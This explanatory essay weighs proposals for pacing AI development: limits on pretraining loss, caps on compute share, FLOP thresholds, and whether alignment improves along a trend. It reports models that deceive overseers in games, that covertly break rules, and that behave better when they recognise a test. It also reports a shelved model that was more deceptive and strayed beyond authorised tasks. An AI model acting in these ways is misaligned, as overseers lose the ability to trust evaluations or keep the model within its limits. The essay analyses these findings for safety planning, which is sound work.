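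Loss has an advantage over compute here because it reflects improvements in algorithms. If a company learns to train the same model with a sixth of the compute, and uses the compute it saves to train a better model, it gets closer to a loss limit but no closer to a compute limit. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes, METR prefers loss for roughly this reason.

The first difficulty people raised was comparing companies. Loss is an average over tokens, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give exactly the same probability to a passage as a whole, so that each has a total loss of 130 on it. If one model's developers divide the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 170, the losses are

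$$\frac{130}{130} = 1.00 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{130}{170} \approx 0.76$$

On OpenAI's scale, that is nearly the whole gap between GPT-3.5 and the model that began producing major results in mathematics. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach an unadjusted limit sooner. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment isn't hard. They seem right, since an auditor can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

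Kaplan's objections are more fundamental. He welcomed the proposal and shares its aim, which he describes as preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. But 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) lists three drawbacks he sees in basing a limit on loss.

A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

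Another is that companies could cheat by changing the training so that the loss gets worse but the model barely does. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, the first such word in the test adds $-\log 0$ to its loss, which is infinite. Any auditor would spot that trick, but Larsen et al. expect subtler ones, and sometimes it won't be clear whether a change in training is a trick.

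The last drawback Kaplan raises is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a limit on loss could make models somewhat less capable and less safe.

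He would therefore track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This tracking could work together with Amodei's proposed waiting period. The three are closer than loss to what people worry about, but they are harder to measure, as the wide range in METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic showed.

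Larsen and colleagues still think that a limit on loss would be good, though not as good as other plans. Their main worry is what they call overhang, in which researchers keep finding better algorithms during the limit without using them. If algorithms became six times as efficient in a year, a company that abandoned the limit could gain a sixfold jump in effective compute with its next training run. They also suspect that further reinforcement learning may be enough to turn a current pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Without such evidence, the milestone in Pachocki's proposal is either vague or out of reach.

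### Limits on compute

The AI Futures Project would instead limit the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable, though not the size of any one training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company record what all its chips are doing and publish the share of compute going to each use, and that an independent auditor check these figures. In the paper's made-up example, a company spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. Under the plan, it would move most of that 64% to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate very roughly that capping the share spent on making models more capable at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself.

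The cap deals with algorithmic overhang better than a limit on loss does, because it covers the experiments in which researchers find better algorithms. It creates a different overhang, since a company could switch its chips back to the capped work overnight. It also requires deciding which work makes models more capable, and Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of such work. For example, a better way to detect errors in training data could serve safety and capability equally. In the longer version on the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic checks. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%.

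Companies have begun to publish some of the necessary figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents.

Existing rules mostly use a simpler quantity, the compute that goes into one model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models above 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below that line. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he warned that a 10²⁶ threshold alone can miss highly capable models, and said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold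 to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently.

Lowering the threshold tenfold helps for a limited time. If algorithms become $g$ times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now will need only 10²⁵ after

$$\frac{\log 10}{\log g} \text{ years}$$

That is about 15 months at the recent estimate of sixfold a year, and about 25 months at threefold. Any fixed number therefore has to be lowered repeatedly, and each reduction covers more small developers.

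The disclosure is a bigger problem for international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post (backslashN, 2026), considers a proposed agreement called Plan A. Under the plan, developers would share new algorithms openly because inspectors would watch every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters that nobody watches may be enough to use the algorithms dangerously. Another reader concluded that secret projects are easier than the plan assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

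Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most", so Anthropic's largest models could have used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that the methods of 2026 have cut this to about 10²⁶. If those guesses are right, a secret project would still need a large cluster to match that model today. The disclosure also covered only released models, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, one of them clearly stronger than its best public model. So compute still seems useful for deciding which developers to inspect, but it is a bad measure of how dangerous a particular model is and gets worse every year.

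### Whether alignment follows a trend

Some plans assume that alignment will improve as models become more capable, and some pessimists assume that it will get worse. Either assumption could be right, but nobody has a scaling curve for alignment comparable to the ones for loss.

The closest thing to a measured trend for alignment is probably a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues of how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. They had models play games in which one side tries to deceive or defeat an overseer, and rated both sides as chess players are rated. When the overseer was rated 400 points lower, a gap at which a chess player should score about one point in eleven, it succeeded 52% of the time in a debate, 14% in the party game Mafia, 10% at spotting sabotaged code and 9% in a war game. The rates fell further as the gap grew, which is worrying if models improve faster than their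 overseers. But the study measured only oversight, in a few artificial games, and doesn't show whether a model would try to deceive anyone without being told to.

Other results are mixed. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to follow written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. In 2026, Alexander Hägele and colleagues separated errors in which a model consistently does the wrong thing from errors in which it is erratic. Models became more erratic the longer they reasoned, but the effect of model size varied between experiments.

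The improvement in o3 has a complication. After the training, the model more often recognised that it was in a test, and it behaved better when it did. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour when it sees no test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 10% |
| 80% | 2% | 10% |

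A researcher who plots the middle column of these invented numbers will report a fourfold improvement, though the model's conduct outside tests hasn't changed. Loss doesn't have this problem, because a held-out text stays the same however capable the model is. Pachocki expects the problem to grow. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, he predicts that models will become more aware of being tested and that the main methods of checking alignment will become less reliable. Extrapolations of alignment scores are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which are the ones plans most need them for.

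OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 show how uneven progress can be. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later, its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 28 September, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that the company had dropped its planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

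If the reports of more deception are right, this one failure refutes the idea that every new version is at least as well aligned as the last. It doesn't establish a decline, since a later model came out within two months. It also supports checking finished models, because testing revealed a problem that a forecast from GPT-6 might have missed. But it is a reason to distrust any trend drawn through public models. If companies release only the models that pass, the public record will look steadier than what happens inside the companies.

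### Choosing a plan while the claim is open

People who make alignment plans can't wait for the sufficiency claim to be settled, and often they don't need to. Suppose a research funder has to choose between preparing for AI built with today's recipe and preparing for a method nobody has invented yet. The figures below are invented and measure harm and wasted effort in arbitrary units.

| Plan | Cost if the sufficiency claim is true | Cost if it is false |
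|---|---|---|
| Prepare for today's recipe | 20 | 30 |
| Prepare for an unknown method | 100 | 10 |

If the claim is true with probability $p$, the expected loss is $20p + 30(1-p)$ for the first plan and $100p + 10(1-p)$ for the second.

| Probability of the sufficiency claim | Today's recipe | Unknown method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 19 |
| 20% | 28 | 28 |
| 50% | 25 | 55 |
| 80% | 22 | 82 |

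The first plan is better if the probability that scaling will work is above 20%. A sceptic who puts it at 30% and an enthusiast who puts it at 80% can therefore argue for years and still choose the same plan. The threshold is fairly low because being unprepared for today's recipe is 80 units worse than being prepared for it, while preparing for it needlessly is only 20 units worse than not preparing. This is basically Christiano's argument with numbers added.

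The table also shows when evidence is worth waiting for. In the earlier example of a sharp prediction, someone who started at 40% moved to 77% if the prediction came true and 27% if it failed. Both are above 20%, so the result couldn't change this funder's choice.

The switching point depends on the costs. Suppose preparing for today's recipe also meant halting profitable work, and so cost 90 units instead of 30 when the claim is false. The switch would then come at 50%, and someone who gave the claim a 40% chance would choose the other plan. The result of the sharp prediction would be well worth waiting for, because a success would change that person's decision.

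Soares's objection also changes the numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that safeguards tested on today's models fail when they are needed, leaving people no better off than if they had never prepared. The first plan's expected loss if the claim is true then rises from 20 to 60, and the switching point rises from 20% to 33%. If the chance of failure is close to 100%, the first plan is hardly ever worth choosing, and the second still has a loss of 100 if the claim is true. Someone who believes that would want a third row in the table, for slowing development down. How much slowing down helps depends on what people do with the time, and Larsen and Dean think the year their own plan might gain would most likely not be enough by itself to prevent an AI takeover.
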